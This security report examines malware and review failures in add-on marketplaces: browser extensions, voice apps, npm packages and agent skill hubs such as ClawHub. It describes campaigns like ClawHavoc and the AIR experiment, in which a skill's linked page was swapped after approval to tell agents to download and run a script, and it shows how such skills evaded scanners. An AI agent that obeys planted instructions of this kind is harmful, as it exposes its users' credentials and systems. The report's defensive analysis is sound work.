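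Google's recent figures do not show whether Play has become safer. Google (2026) reports that in 2025 it kept more than 1.75 million policy-violating apps off Play and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. In 2024 it rejected 2.36 million apps and blocked 158,000 accounts, according to TechSpot. Google takes the 2025 figures as a sign that its defences are discouraging attackers, and it credits measures such as verifying developers' identities. Fewer rejections could mean fewer attempts, but they could also mean that more bad apps got through. TechRadar's *Google rejected nearly two million Android apps* mentions that each app now undergoes 10,000 safety checks, but that number measures effort rather than how many bad apps the checks catch.

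### The same extension in two stores

A fairer comparison would look at the same extension from the same publisher in each store. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) came close, because it examined extensions that developers had published for both Chrome and Microsoft Edge. The two browsers support nearly the same extensions, so a developer can offer almost identical code in both stores.

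The researchers examined 79 pairs in which Google had removed the Chrome version for malware. In 43 of them, the Edge version had also disappeared. By comparing the code of the remaining pairs, the researchers identified 11 malicious extensions, with almost 134,000 users, that were still on Edge when the study ended in March 2025. These had stayed there for an average of 551 days after Google removed their Chrome versions, and some had received updates during that time.

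In December 2025, Chaudhry and colleagues reported seven extensions that were still malicious and available. Microsoft confirmed five and removed them within a day. The 551-day delay therefore seems to have come from Microsoft not knowing where to look. A routine exchange of removal notices between stores might have prevented most of it.

Every pair in the study's sample started with a removal by Google, so the study could not find malware that Microsoft had caught first. Its results therefore do not show that Google reviews extensions better than Microsoft does. Nobody outside Microsoft can easily run the reverse comparison, because Edge's store does not publish its reasons for removing extensions.

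Google's own labels are incomplete too. Between June 2022 and March 2025, 72% of removals from Chrome's store carried no public reason, so it is unclear whether Google or the developer withdrew those extensions. Google listed 3% of removals as malware. It also reinstated 104 extensions that it had removed for malware, and it sometimes changed the stated reason for a removal later, even though the extension hadn't changed. Hsu and colleagues' count of 280 million users depends on these labels.

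### Add-ons that run on the developer's server

Reviewers of browser extensions and phone apps can usually read most of the code, but reviewers of voice apps often can't. Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant let outside developers publish voice apps, which Amazon calls skills. Much of a voice app can run on the developer's own server, where reviewers can test its answers but can't read the code that produces them. Voice apps therefore work more like remote MCP servers than like the written skills that agents load.

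In a 2020 experiment, researchers spent 15 months deliberately submitting voice apps that broke Amazon's and Google's rules on content and privacy. Amazon certified all 234 apps it received, and Google certified 148 of 381, or 39%. *A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (2021) reports that Amazon's testing appeared to be largely manual and tried few spoken responses.

The experiment measured whether bad add-ons passed review, not whether they hurt anyone. Unlike Google's 96.5% figure for Chrome, though, its results rest on a known number of bad add-ons, because the researchers submitted them. The gap between the two companies' results also suggests that more careful testing can catch many bad add-ons even when reviewers can't see the code, although the two companies did not receive identical submissions.

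Passing the test guarantees little about a voice app's later behaviour, because the developer can change what the server does after certification. The survey recommends that stores recertify a voice app whenever any part of it changes, and that they get access to the server code. Recertification largely depends on that access, because a store cannot reliably notice a change on a machine it does not control. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) says this kind of architecture makes certification "a seemingly intractable problem". A marketplace that reviewed the accountant's calendar connector would have the same problem, because the connector runs on the scheduling firm's server.

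## How have marketplaces for agent add-ons performed?

Agent skills date from October 2025, so their marketplaces have a short record. The best-documented marketplace is ClawHub, where people share skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. In January 2026 ClawHub had almost no entry checks, and by the end of the month attackers were using it to spread malware.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, states that at that time anyone could publish a skill if they had a week-old account on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. Four days later, seven attackers published 386 more.

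Most of these skills contained almost no harmful code. They looked like useful tools, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a YouTube video summariser, but their setup instructions told users to first install a "prerequisite", which was the malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month, as Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) explains. This malware steals passwords, browser data, chat logs and cryptocurrency wallets. A harness's permissions do little to stop this trick, because a command that the user pastes into a terminal runs outside the agent.

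Antivirus software did not help much either. VirusTotal, a Google service, runs files through many antivirus engines. Its *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes one such skill, "Yahoo Finance", which none of the engines flagged because the package contained almost no code to examine. A language model that read the skill's written instructions did detect the pattern.

Koi researcher Oren Yomtov, working with an OpenClaw agent, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and reported on 1 February that 341 were malicious. Of these, 335 belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The attackers disguised 111 skills as cryptocurrency tools and gave 29 others names similar to ClawHub's own. Two of the six malicious skills outside the campaign were working search tools with a backdoor deep in their code.

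Two larger totals soon followed. Antiy published a total of 1,184 on 5 February, and Koi published one of 824 on 16 February, when the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Antiy's total is higher because it covers every malicious package that had ever appeared on ClawHub, including those already removed. Antiy does not say whether it counted several versions of one skill separately. Two of the twelve accounts on its list had uploaded 90% of the packages.

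The number of different attacks was far smaller than any of these totals. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) removed the duplicates, which left 193, and judged 148 of those to be malicious. A marketplace that compared new skills with known bad ones could probably have stopped much of the campaign. Google had made little use of such comparisons in Chrome's store.

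The harm to users is less clear. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still available on 5 February. They had been downloaded 14,285 times in total, but download counts do not show how many people followed the setup instructions. Koi, Antiy and VirusTotal did not count infected computers.

### Screening and what got past it

OpenClaw first let users report skills on its marketplace, ClawHub, which hid any skill that more than a few users had reported. This could only help after people had installed the skill. OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill. As OpenClaw described the process in February, ClawHub computed a fingerprint of the skill's files and looked it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal had no analysis on record, ClawHub uploaded the files, and a language model assessed the instructions and any scripts they mentioned. ClawHub approved skills with a benign verdict,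 put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It repeated the scan every day.

OpenClaw warned users that a clean scan did not make a skill safe, because a skill could use ordinary language to direct an agent to do harm without matching any virus signature. It also built ClawScan, which began as an AI agent that looked for risks specific to agents.

Some malicious skills still got through. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026:

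- **Two password stealers.** Their author published them on 17 May and used the same fake-prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other.
- **One older piece of malware.** Its author had exploited a limit on what many scanners will process. Another security company had publicly exposed this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.
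- **A financial adviser.** It made the agent recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The list of products came from the publisher's server, so the publisher could change the advice after installation.
- **A cryptocurrency scheme.** Agents with this skill pooled their owners' money to launch a new token, and the operator bought in first at the lowest price.

Ordinary malware detection failed to catch the first three skills. The two password stealers are the more worrying of these because their method had been public for over three months. The last two skills contain no malware, so catching them would have required judging whether a business arrangement was fair to the user, which is much harder. Unit 42 does not report how many skills it examined, so these five don't give a failure rate. Unit 42's parent company now sells Koi's product, so the two sets of findings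 are not fully independent. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts.

In June, OpenClaw rebuilt ClawScan with the chipmaker NVIDIA so that it checks skills before they are published. According to OpenClaw, an AI agent now rates each skill clean, suspicious or malicious, based on the scanners' findings and the skill's origin and moderation history. One of the scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, checks for hidden instructions, excessive access and mismatches between a skill's description and its behaviour. A SkillSpector finding cannot block a skill by itself.

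### ClawHub by autumn 2026

ClawHub kept growing after the attacks. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 65,175 listings in June and 68,096 in mid-July. Yang and colleagues collected 85,130 for a paper that appeared in November. Growth had already peaked by then, as more listings dated from March than from any other month.

The screening had also changed again. OpenClaw's July documentation for the tool, *ClawScan* (2026), lists SkillSpector, OpenClaw's own rules and the AI judge as the production setup. VirusTotal is not part of that setup but may still run separately. Yang and colleagues also list a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent.

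These scanners produce many warnings. SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills in Yang and colleagues' collection. Few Android users read the permission lists that most apps once displayed, and most users may likewise ignore a warning that appears on nearly half of a marketplace. Feedback from other users offers little guidance either, since Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment.

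The June version of ClawScan rated 206 of 67,453 skills malicious, or 0.3%, compared with the 12% that Koi had found in February. The two figures come from different methods, and the marketplace had grown enormously and removed the early malware in between, so the difference does not show a fortyfold improvement. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc and Paz, 2026), the paper that accompanies the June results, does not offer them as an estimate of how common malicious skills are. Blocking known malware very likely protected some users, but the size of the benefit is unknown without a count of infections before and after. Attackers were still active in May, when Unit 42 found that a server from the original campaign was still in use.

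### Why published rates run from 0.16% to 26%

Two large studies of other marketplaces reached very different results. Both teams collected skills from SkillsMP and skills.rest, which mainly index skills that developers keep on GitHub.

For *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 and analysed the 31,132 left after removing duplicates, very short skills and other unsuitable entries. Their software combined fixed rules with language models to look for 14 patterns they called vulnerabilities, and 26.1% of the skills matched at least one. They used the term broadly, for malicious code, careless code and anything that might enable harm, so a skill could qualify because it did not specify the exact version of some software it used. Only 5.2% had a pattern that strongly suggested malice, and some of those may have been legitimate security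 tools.

The figure remains high after correcting for the software's errors. In a test against 200 skills labelled by people, 86.7% of the software's detections were correct, and it found 82.5% of the true cases. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the false detections and missed cases nearly cancel out, and the corrected figure is about 27%.

A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, set out to confirm actual malice. They began with 98,380 skills and narrowed them down in stages:

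1. Fixed rules and a language model picked out 4,287 suspicious skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these several times in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. In 762 cases they saw a warning sign, such as a fake key leaving the container.
3. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

One actor was responsible for 54.1% of the confirmed skills, most of which imitated well-known brands.

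The 0.16% figure could be too low, because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that looked harmless at the first stage. Each run was also limited to 60 seconds, so an attacker could avoid detection by delaying the malicious behavior. The figure could also be too high, because experts can disagree about an author's intentions even after reading a skill in full. When Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 skills, they agreed that 95 were malicious, considered 34 benign and placed the rest in between.

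| Study | Marketplace and date | What counts | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | ClawHub, June 2026 | The AI judge's "suspicious" verdict | 37.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | SkillsMP and skills.rest, December 2025 | Any risky pattern | 26.1% |
| Koi | ClawHub, 1 February 2026 | Malicious, according to Koi's audit | 11.9% |
| Koi | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | Malicious, according to Koi's scans | about 7.7% |
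| OpenClaw | ClawHub, June 2026 | The AI judge's "malicious" verdict | 0.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | SkillsMP and skills.rest, January 2026 | Malicious behaviour in a test run, then confirmed by hand | 0.16% |

The gap between 26.1% and 0.16% comes mostly from what was counted. The higher figure covers skills in which something could go wrong, while the lower one covers only skills that researchers had caught misbehaving. Both come from the same two marketplaces, a month apart, so place and date can't explain much of the difference.

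Koi's 11.9% instead reflects a single campaign that had flooded a small marketplace with 335 near-identical skills. Without them, Koi's audit would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the lowest rate in the table.

The share of listings that are harmful is therefore a poor guide to a user's risk, because one person with a script can multiply it overnight. As in Chrome's store, harm depends more on how many times those listings are installed. On ClawHub, the most popular 10% of skills receive 47% of downloads.

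### What scanners can judge in written instructions

Scanners are good at recognising known malware and fairly good at spotting suspicious code. Written instructions are harder to assess because their effect can depend on facts outside the skill. Copying invoices to the "records" address in the accountant's follow-up skill is bookkeeping if the address belongs to her own firm, but a scanner that has only the skill's files cannot determine who owns it.

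This ambiguity leads to false alarms. Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills and examined why the detectors flagged harmless ones. The most common reason, in 36% of the findings they analysed, was access to passwords, keys or local settings. One detector blocked a phone-call skill because it sent its access key to the company that issued the key, which is how such services normally identify their customers.

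The ambiguity also leads to misses. Detectors that use a language model often found the harmful instruction but classified it as harmless or out of scope. This happened in 324 of the 412 misses by Tencent's scanner.

The best detector in the test missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. Malicious skills are rare, so most of its alerts on a real marketplace would be false alarms. If ClawHub had run it on the 67,453 skills from June, and exactly 206 of them were malicious, it would have caught about 192 and also flagged more than 4,200 harmless ones. Reviewers would have had to read about 22 false alarms for each malicious skill it caught. ClawHub's own rules flagged no harmless skills in the test but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

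Results also depend on the language model inside the detector. The best detector flagged 31% of harmless skills when it ran on GPT-5.4 instead of a smaller open model. The test also excluded borderline skills, so performance in a real marketplace is probably worse.

Scanners also often disagree. In Xiong and Zhang's data, at least one of ClawHub's three scanners flagged a skill that another passed for 23,702 of 61,990 skills. OpenClaw's documentation describes a deliberately malicious skill written by security researchers. It claims to summarise a spreadsheet but also prints the computer's environment variables, where people often keep passwords. Cisco's scanner rated it safe, while SkillSpector advised caution.

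OpenClaw treats such disagreement between scanners as a reason to have an AI judge weigh all the evidence. Of the 206 skills the judge called malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. These figures can't show which scanner is more accurate, because the judge was given both scanners' findings before it decided.

#### Looking at the surrounding project

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Matters* that scanners on ClawHub and a second marketplace, skills.sh, flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills, depending on the scanner. Many skills are part of a larger software project, which can explain behaviour that looks suspicious in isolation. The researchers therefore took 2,887 skills on GitHub that both Cisco's scanner and their own language model had flagged, and had a language model compare each one with the documentation and code around it. Only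 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

That is 0.52% of skills that two scanners had already flagged, which is strong evidence of false alarms but weaker evidence that the other 2,872 are safe. The model read only short extracts from each project, and the 15 were cases where the whole project looked suspicious, so an attacker who added one bad skill to an ordinary project might have passed. Two reviewers checked 18 of the projects by hand and considered all of them benign, but a sample of 18 could easily come out clean even if one project in ten were malicious. The test excluded ClawHub's skills because they have no GitHub project attached.

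The method costs only about one cent per skill. Attackers can write convincing documentation too, so the method would be most useful for deciding which warnings a person should read first.

#### Code and prompt injection

Real malicious skills are so alike that a detector can score well by recognising one campaign. Guo and colleagues therefore generated more, covering a wide range of attacks, and kept the 3,214 that worked when an agent ran them in a sandbox. They added the 703 real skills and 27 from other tools' test sets, for a total of 3,944 malicious skills, and compared these with 4,000 popular ClawHub skills that they presumed harmless.

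The strongest detector for skills caught 98.4% of attacks that relied on malicious code, but did far worse on prompt injection and other attempts to take control of the agent. Cisco's scanner, using a language model, caught 92.7% of all malicious skills but also flagged 37% of the harmless ones. Snyk's scanner flagged 2% of the harmless skills but missed 71% of the malicious ones.

VirusTotal was among the best detectors on the real skills but near the bottom on the wider range, and its detection rate differed by as much as 66 percentage points between the two tests. Two accounts had published 81% of the real skills, so a service that recognised their work would do very well on that test but might not recognise the next campaign.

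Only 12 of the 703 real skills were written to change the agent's goals, identity or rules, so prompt injection does not yet appear to be the main danger in skills. It also works less often, with about 76% of the prompt injections that the researchers generated succeeding, compared with 95% of the attacks through code. Attackers have had little reason to switch while fake prerequisites still work. If marketplaces get better at blocking those, attackers may turn to written instructions, which detectors are worst at catching.

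### Entry rules across skill marketplaces

Most skill marketplaces check less than ClawHub does. Many resemble search engines, listing skills that stay in their authors' GitHub projects.

| Marketplace | How a skill gets listed | Security checks | Where the files are |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | The author uploads it, using a GitHub account | Several scanners and an AI judge, which can block it | On ClawHub |
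| SkillsDirectory | The author submits it, using a GitHub account, and moderators decide | More than 50 fixed rules | Mostly on GitHub |
| skills.sh | Someone installs it with the marketplace's tool | Scanners from three security companies | On GitHub |
| SkillsMP | The marketplace finds it on GitHub | None | On GitHub |
| skills.rest | The marketplace finds it on GitHub | None | On GitHub |

The entries for ClawHub, SkillsDirectory and skills.sh draw on Holzbauer and colleagues, who examined these marketplaces in March. The entries on scanners also draw on a more recent survey by Yang and colleagues. The rule at skills.sh is especially loose, since an author does not need an account. Where a skill's files stay on GitHub, its author can also change them after a scanner has passed the skill.

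Security ratings can mean different things across marketplaces. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) describes another marketplace, SkillHub, which scores security alongside qualities such as practicality and innovation. ClawHub's AI judge assesses whether a skill's access to credentials, installation method and other privileges fit its stated purpose.

SkillsMP, which has no scanner, indexes more than four million skill files. Anthropic, which created the skill format, advises people to install only from trusted sources, but a list that long gives them little help in deciding whom to trust. Marketplaces without scanners can still act on a warning. SkillsMP and skills.rest removed all 157 skills that outside researchers, Liu and colleagues, found and reported to them.

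## What happens when an approved add-on changes?

A marketplace reviews an add-on's files as they are on one day, but a user may keep the add-on for years. In that time the publisher may release new versions or lose control of the account, and the web pages the add-on relies on may change. Many hosts install new versions automatically. This is usually good for security, because fixes reach people who would never have looked for them, but it also delivers malicious updates to everyone who already trusted the add-on, so an attacker doesn't have to attract new users.

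### A stolen publisher account

Cyberhaven sells data protection software that includes a Chrome extension. The extension had over 400,000 users, according to LayerX (2024), another security vendor. On 24 December 2024, a Cyberhaven employee clicked a link in a phishing email aimed at extension developers. The link led to a genuine Google page, where the employee unwittingly let an outside application act on the company's Chrome Web Store account, so the attacker didn't need the password. The employee had two-factor login and Google's Advanced Protection but received no request for a second factor, according to Cyberhaven (2024).

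The attacker then copied the clean extension, added code that collected Facebook login tokens and advertising account details, and uploaded the result as a new version. Google reviewed and approved this version for its store. Reviewing every update is therefore not enough, at least when the malicious code is a small addition to a product with a good record.

*Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024) dates the malicious activity from 1:32 on 25 December to 2:50 on 26 December (UTC), just over 25 hours. Cyberhaven's security team noticed after about 22 hours and removed the package within another hour. Only browsers that updated automatically in that period received the code, so the number of victims was probably well below 400,000.

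The campaign that compromised Cyberhaven's extension may also have compromised more than 30 others, with 2.6 million users in total, according to outside investigators cited in Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025). CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Chrome Browser Extensions* lists several AI assistants among them.

One of the weaknesses was easy to fix. Chrome's store sends notices of new releases to individual account holders, and Cyberhaven now forwards them to its security staff. A publisher that is told about a release is well placed to recognise whether the release is its own.

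### A worm in a package registry

A single stolen account can lead to many others if its owner's users are also publishers. This is common on npm, the GitHub-owned registry where JavaScript developers share packages of ready-made code. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm in the following way:

1. A developer installed an infected package, and a script in it ran during installation.
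2. The script searched the developer's machine for credentials, such as access tokens for GitHub and cloud services.
3. It sent these to the attacker and also posted them in a public GitHub project.
4. It logged in to npm as the developer, added itself to the developer's own packages and published them as new versions.

NCSC NZ's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) sets out most of this sequence. According to CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025), the security company Socket disclosed the attack on 15 September, within about a day of the first infected packages. On 23 September, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reported that the attack had reached more than 180 packages, while CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025)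 reported more than 500. Both figures count packages rather than victims, and one package may have thousands of users or none.

GitHub ended this first wave by removing the infected packages and blocking uploads that matched the malware, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wormable Malware Triggers GitHub’s Push for Stronger npm Security*. A second version of the worm appeared ten weeks later, and Fortinet dates the first reports of it to 24 November.

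A similar attack now targets agent skills. In November 2026 the security company AIR described TrojanPony, a campaign that hides malware in imitations of popular coding skills. The malware steals developers' credentials and uses them to infect other software projects. It had affected 487 GitHub projects, according to *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (2026). Coding agents are well suited to spreading a worm because they often hold the credentials needed to publish code.

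### An MCP server that copied its users' email

Sometimes an add-on's own developer makes the harmful change. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to Postmark published an npm package called postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email through the service. The early versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

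Koi, the security company that later audited ClawHub, exposed the change after about a week, and the developer deleted the package. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, and Koi guessed from this that around 300 organisations were using it. Deleting it did not stop existing copies from sending the emails.

Securing publishers' accounts would not have prevented this, since the account's rightful owner made the change. Permissions would not have helped much either, because the blind copy used the same access as the legitimate message.

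### Abandoned addresses

If a marketplace only links to skills on GitHub, an attacker can also take over a skill without breaking into its author's account. When an author changes their username, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, but anyone can register the old username. An attacker who registers it and recreates the project receives the marketplace's traffic and benefits from the trust the original author built up.

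Holzbauer and colleagues demonstrated this takeover in their study of skill scanners. They found seven vulnerable projects that supplied 121 listed skills, the most popular of which had more than 2,000 downloads, according to a summary by CraftedSignal (2026). A separate 2026 report, which called the technique SkillJacking, gave a much higher count of 925 skills and 134,000 agents. These figures measure how far an attack could reach and do not show that anyone lost data.

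This problem is easier to fix than the others. A marketplace could record the exact version it reviewed and refuse to serve anything else from that address. An attacker who controlled the address could then deliver only the original author's files.

### A page swapped after approval

Recording an add-on's exact version fails when the harmful part was never in its files. In June 2026 AIR demonstrated this with "brand-landingpage", a skill for building a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill contained no malicious code. It instructed the agent to read Stitch's documentation at a web address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR, and to install whatever software the documentation required.

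At first the link led to the genuine documentation. AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), and the maintainer accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers and designers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried had rated the skill safe. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the linked page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, which AIR used to count about 26,000 agents.

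That number comes from AIR alone, and AIR was about to launch its own managed marketplace for skills. The method is much better established, because three weeks earlier another security company, Trail of Bits, had got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners that skills.sh uses. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) checked the traces the experiment left on GitHub and found that the skill was still in the collection on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report.

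Hoppe also explains why a careful reader could miss the attack. The skill tells the agent to treat the documentation as the "ground truth", to install what is missing and to avoid bothering the user with technicalities. A competent author would write the same instructions for a new tool that changes often. Only the documentation's address is wrong, and to notice that, a reviewer would have to know where Google keeps the real documentation.

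Criminals have also gotten past review by waiting to make their add-ons malicious. Zenity Labs, a security company, found a campaign on skills.sh in which attackers copied real skills under similar names, waited for downloads to accumulate and then made the copies steal credentials. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that one family of these skills reached 1.7 million installations, but that figure counts repeated downloads, not separate victims. The skills disappeared from the marketplace within 12 hours of Zenity's disclosure. Users still had to delete their installed copies by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

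A linked page can turn harmful even when the skill's author didn't intend it. Authors often put made-up web addresses in their examples, and someone else may own or later register them. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, describes such addresses sending some Mac users to scam sites. A check for malicious authors would not flag those 349 skills.

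### Securing the act of publishing

Most recent work on npm has aimed to make it harder to publish under someone else's name. The four main controls each leave a different gap.

**Two-factor login** requires a second proof of identity besides the password. If that proof is a code the user types, a phishing site can ask for it and immediately use it on the real site. A security key that follows the WebAuthn standard resists this because its response is valid only for the site the browser is visiting. Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of a monitoring company, reports that GitHub advised npm maintainers to switch to WebAuthn for this reason. But two-factor login protects only the login. The Cyberhaven attacker bypassed it using a permission the employee had granted, and Shai-Hulud used credentials already on the victim's machine.

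**Trusted publishing** removes the need to store a long-lived npm token. Many projects publish through a build system, a service that automatically assembles and tests each release. Traditionally, the build system stored this token, and anyone who stole it could use it. With trusted publishing, the build system instead presents a signed statement identifying the project and workflow it is running. The registry checks this against the details the maintainer registered and issues a short-lived credential. Copying the build system's files no longer gives an attacker a lasting token, but an attacker who gains control of the build can still publish.

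**Staged publishing** closes some of that gap. The build system uploads each new version to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* recommends combining it with trusted publishing, so that the workflow can only add to the queue. This would have blocked step 4 of Shai-Hulud, because the worm had tokens but nobody to approve its releases. It would not have stopped the developer of postmark-mcp, who could have approved his own change. Staged publishing also depends on maintainers reviewing what they approve, and npm makes it optional.

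**Provenance records** are signed statements of where a version came from, including the source code and the workflow that built it. They let a user or a program detect a release that did not come from the project's usual build. A valid record does not show that the code is harmless, because an attacker who has taken over the build will get a valid record for a malicious version.

GitHub released staged publishing in May 2026. In June it began making high-impact npm accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to notice a takeover. It also decided to switch off npm's installation scripts by default, which Shai-Hulud used in step 1.

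It is unclear how much these controls have reduced account takeovers. In its summary of the changes, GitHub explains which step of an attack each is meant to block, but doesn't give the number of takeovers before or after any of them. Attacks have continued, and in March 2026 someone used a stolen npm token to publish two malicious versions of axios, one of the most widely used JavaScript packages. PyPI, the main Python registry, has required two-factor login since the start of 2024, but attackers still published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package there in 2026, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026).

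These cases show that takeovers are still possible, but they don't show that takeovers are as common as before. A fair test would compare the rate of takeovers among similar packages with and without a given security control. It would also have to include attacks on build workflows, which GitHub already describes as a common way in. If stolen passwords became rarer but hijacked builds became more common, the controls would have moved attackers to another method and might not have reduced harm.

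### Waiting before installing

Users can also protect themselves, without relying on the publisher, by pinning an installation to one reviewed version. Pinning usually works by recording a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the files does. It would have protected users from the malicious versions of Cyberhaven's extension, postmark-mcp and the packages that Shai-Hulud infected. But pinning also blocks fixes, so users eventually have to update and decide whether to trust the new version.

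One rule for that decision is a cooldown, in which the user's software ignores any new version until it has been public for a set time. This gives others time to detect a malicious version before the user installs it. If the registry removes a malicious version *w* hours after publication, a cooldown of *d* hours protects the user whenever *d* is greater than *w*.

In the axios attack, for example, the malicious versions were available for about three or four hours, so even a 12-hour cooldown on new versions would have blocked them. Users download the package about 100 million times a week, or roughly 600,000 times an hour, though many of those downloads are of older versions.

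Many attacks are nearly as short. William Woodruff, a security engineer who argued for cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten attacks on software packages and found that eight lasted less than a week. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, a later post on the developer blog daniakash.pages.dev, surveyed 21 well-known incidents. A seven-day cooldown would probably have blocked 11 of them and shortened two, but would not have helped with the other eight.

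Five of those eight were never attacks of the kind that a cooldown addresses. Four involved software or web services outside package registries, and the fifth was an accidental flaw. Without them, the success rate rises from 11 of 21 (52%) to 11 of 16 (69%). The survey's durations also allow a comparison of shorter delays:

| Cooldown | Attacks blocked, of the 11 | Attacks added at this length |
|---|---|---|
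| 12 hours | 5 | axios, reviewdog, ua-parser-js, Solana web3.js, Ledger Connect Kit |
| 1 day | 6 | Trivy |
| 3 days | 8 | Nx, Ultralytics |
| 7 days | 11 | tj-actions, torchtriton, Gluestack |

The durations are approximate, so some of these attacks could move up a row. For instance, the survey lists the attack on Nx at about a day, while Datadog Security Labs puts it at around four hours. Either way, most of the benefit comes from the first few days.

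A one-day delay might not have protected browsers from the Cyberhaven attack. Cyberhaven removed the malicious version by 0:54 on 26 December, so a browser that waited exactly one day would have avoided it by about 38 minutes. But if the version was still available until 2:50, when Cyberhaven says the malicious activity ended, the same browser would have installed it. Microsoft's code editor VS Code now delays automatic extension updates by two hours, which would not have stopped an attack like this one. A seven-day cooldown would also have been about a day too short for postmark-mcp.

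Some attacks would get past any reasonable delay. In 2018 the overworked author of event-stream, a popular npm package, handed it over to a volunteer who had offered to help. The volunteer added code that stole from one Bitcoin wallet and did nothing anywhere else, and nobody noticed for about two months. A cooldown long enough to block it would also have delayed every ordinary bug fix by two months.

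Both surveys probably make cooldowns look better than they are. They cover famous attacks, which leaves out the malware that lasts longest because nobody has found it yet. They may also include many of the same attacks. Both estimate what a cooldown would have done in past attacks, rather than measuring whether people who used one had fewer infections.

### If everyone waits, who detects the attack?

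A common objection to cooldowns is that they depend on other people installing packages without waiting. If malicious packages are discovered by the users who install them on the first day, and everyone starts waiting a week, the discovery will come a week later.

Scanners can detect malware before it harms anyone, so this problem is less serious than it would be if victims did most of the detecting. GitHub scans every version of every npm package for malware and has a person confirm each detection before acting. It receives more than 30,000 packages a day, of which hundreds are malicious. Security companies such as Socket also examine new releases, and a publisher can recognise a version it didn't make. A cooldown gives them all time to find a malicious version before users install it.

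The objection is stronger for malware like event-stream's, which was harmless except in its target's own software. Datadog Security Labs expects patient attackers to write more malware like this, with code that stays inactive until the cooldown ends. Scanners could still examine the code throughout the cooldown, but they would not see it misbehave. Cooldowns would then be less effective than the past record suggests, though attackers would have to work harder.

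There will be early users for a long time. Datadog found that half of organisations use at least one package within a day of its release. Some may not know it, because packages bring in other packages automatically.

When a worm is spreading, a cooldown also protects people who do not use it, because fewer infected packages reach them. Suppose each infected publisher infects three others on average. If two-thirds of publishers wait longer than an infected version usually survives, that average falls to one and the outbreak stops growing.

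A week's delay is dangerous when attackers are already exploiting a flaw that the new version repairs. In July 2026, GitHub introduced a default delay in Dependabot, its tool for proposing package updates, that makes an exception for security fixes. Dependabot now waits until a new version has been public for three days, but it proposes security updates immediately. The exception depends on a published warning about the older version, so an attacker can't obtain it just by describing a malicious release as a security fix. A fix for a flaw that has no published warning still has to wait.

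Dependabot's three-day default is a compromise that, according to the table above, would have blocked eight of the 11 short attacks, and possibly a ninth. Snyk, a security company, makes its users wait 21 days for automatic upgrades. The Dependabot default is likely to protect more people than a longer optional delay would, because most developers never change such settings. But it covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes, so a developer who installs a package by hand can still get one published ten minutes earlier.

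### What agent marketplaces have adopted

Agent marketplaces have put most of their effort into scanning. ClawHub's daily rescans can catch a change in a skill's files or a threat that earlier scans missed, but they do not cover a web page that the skill tells an agent to read.

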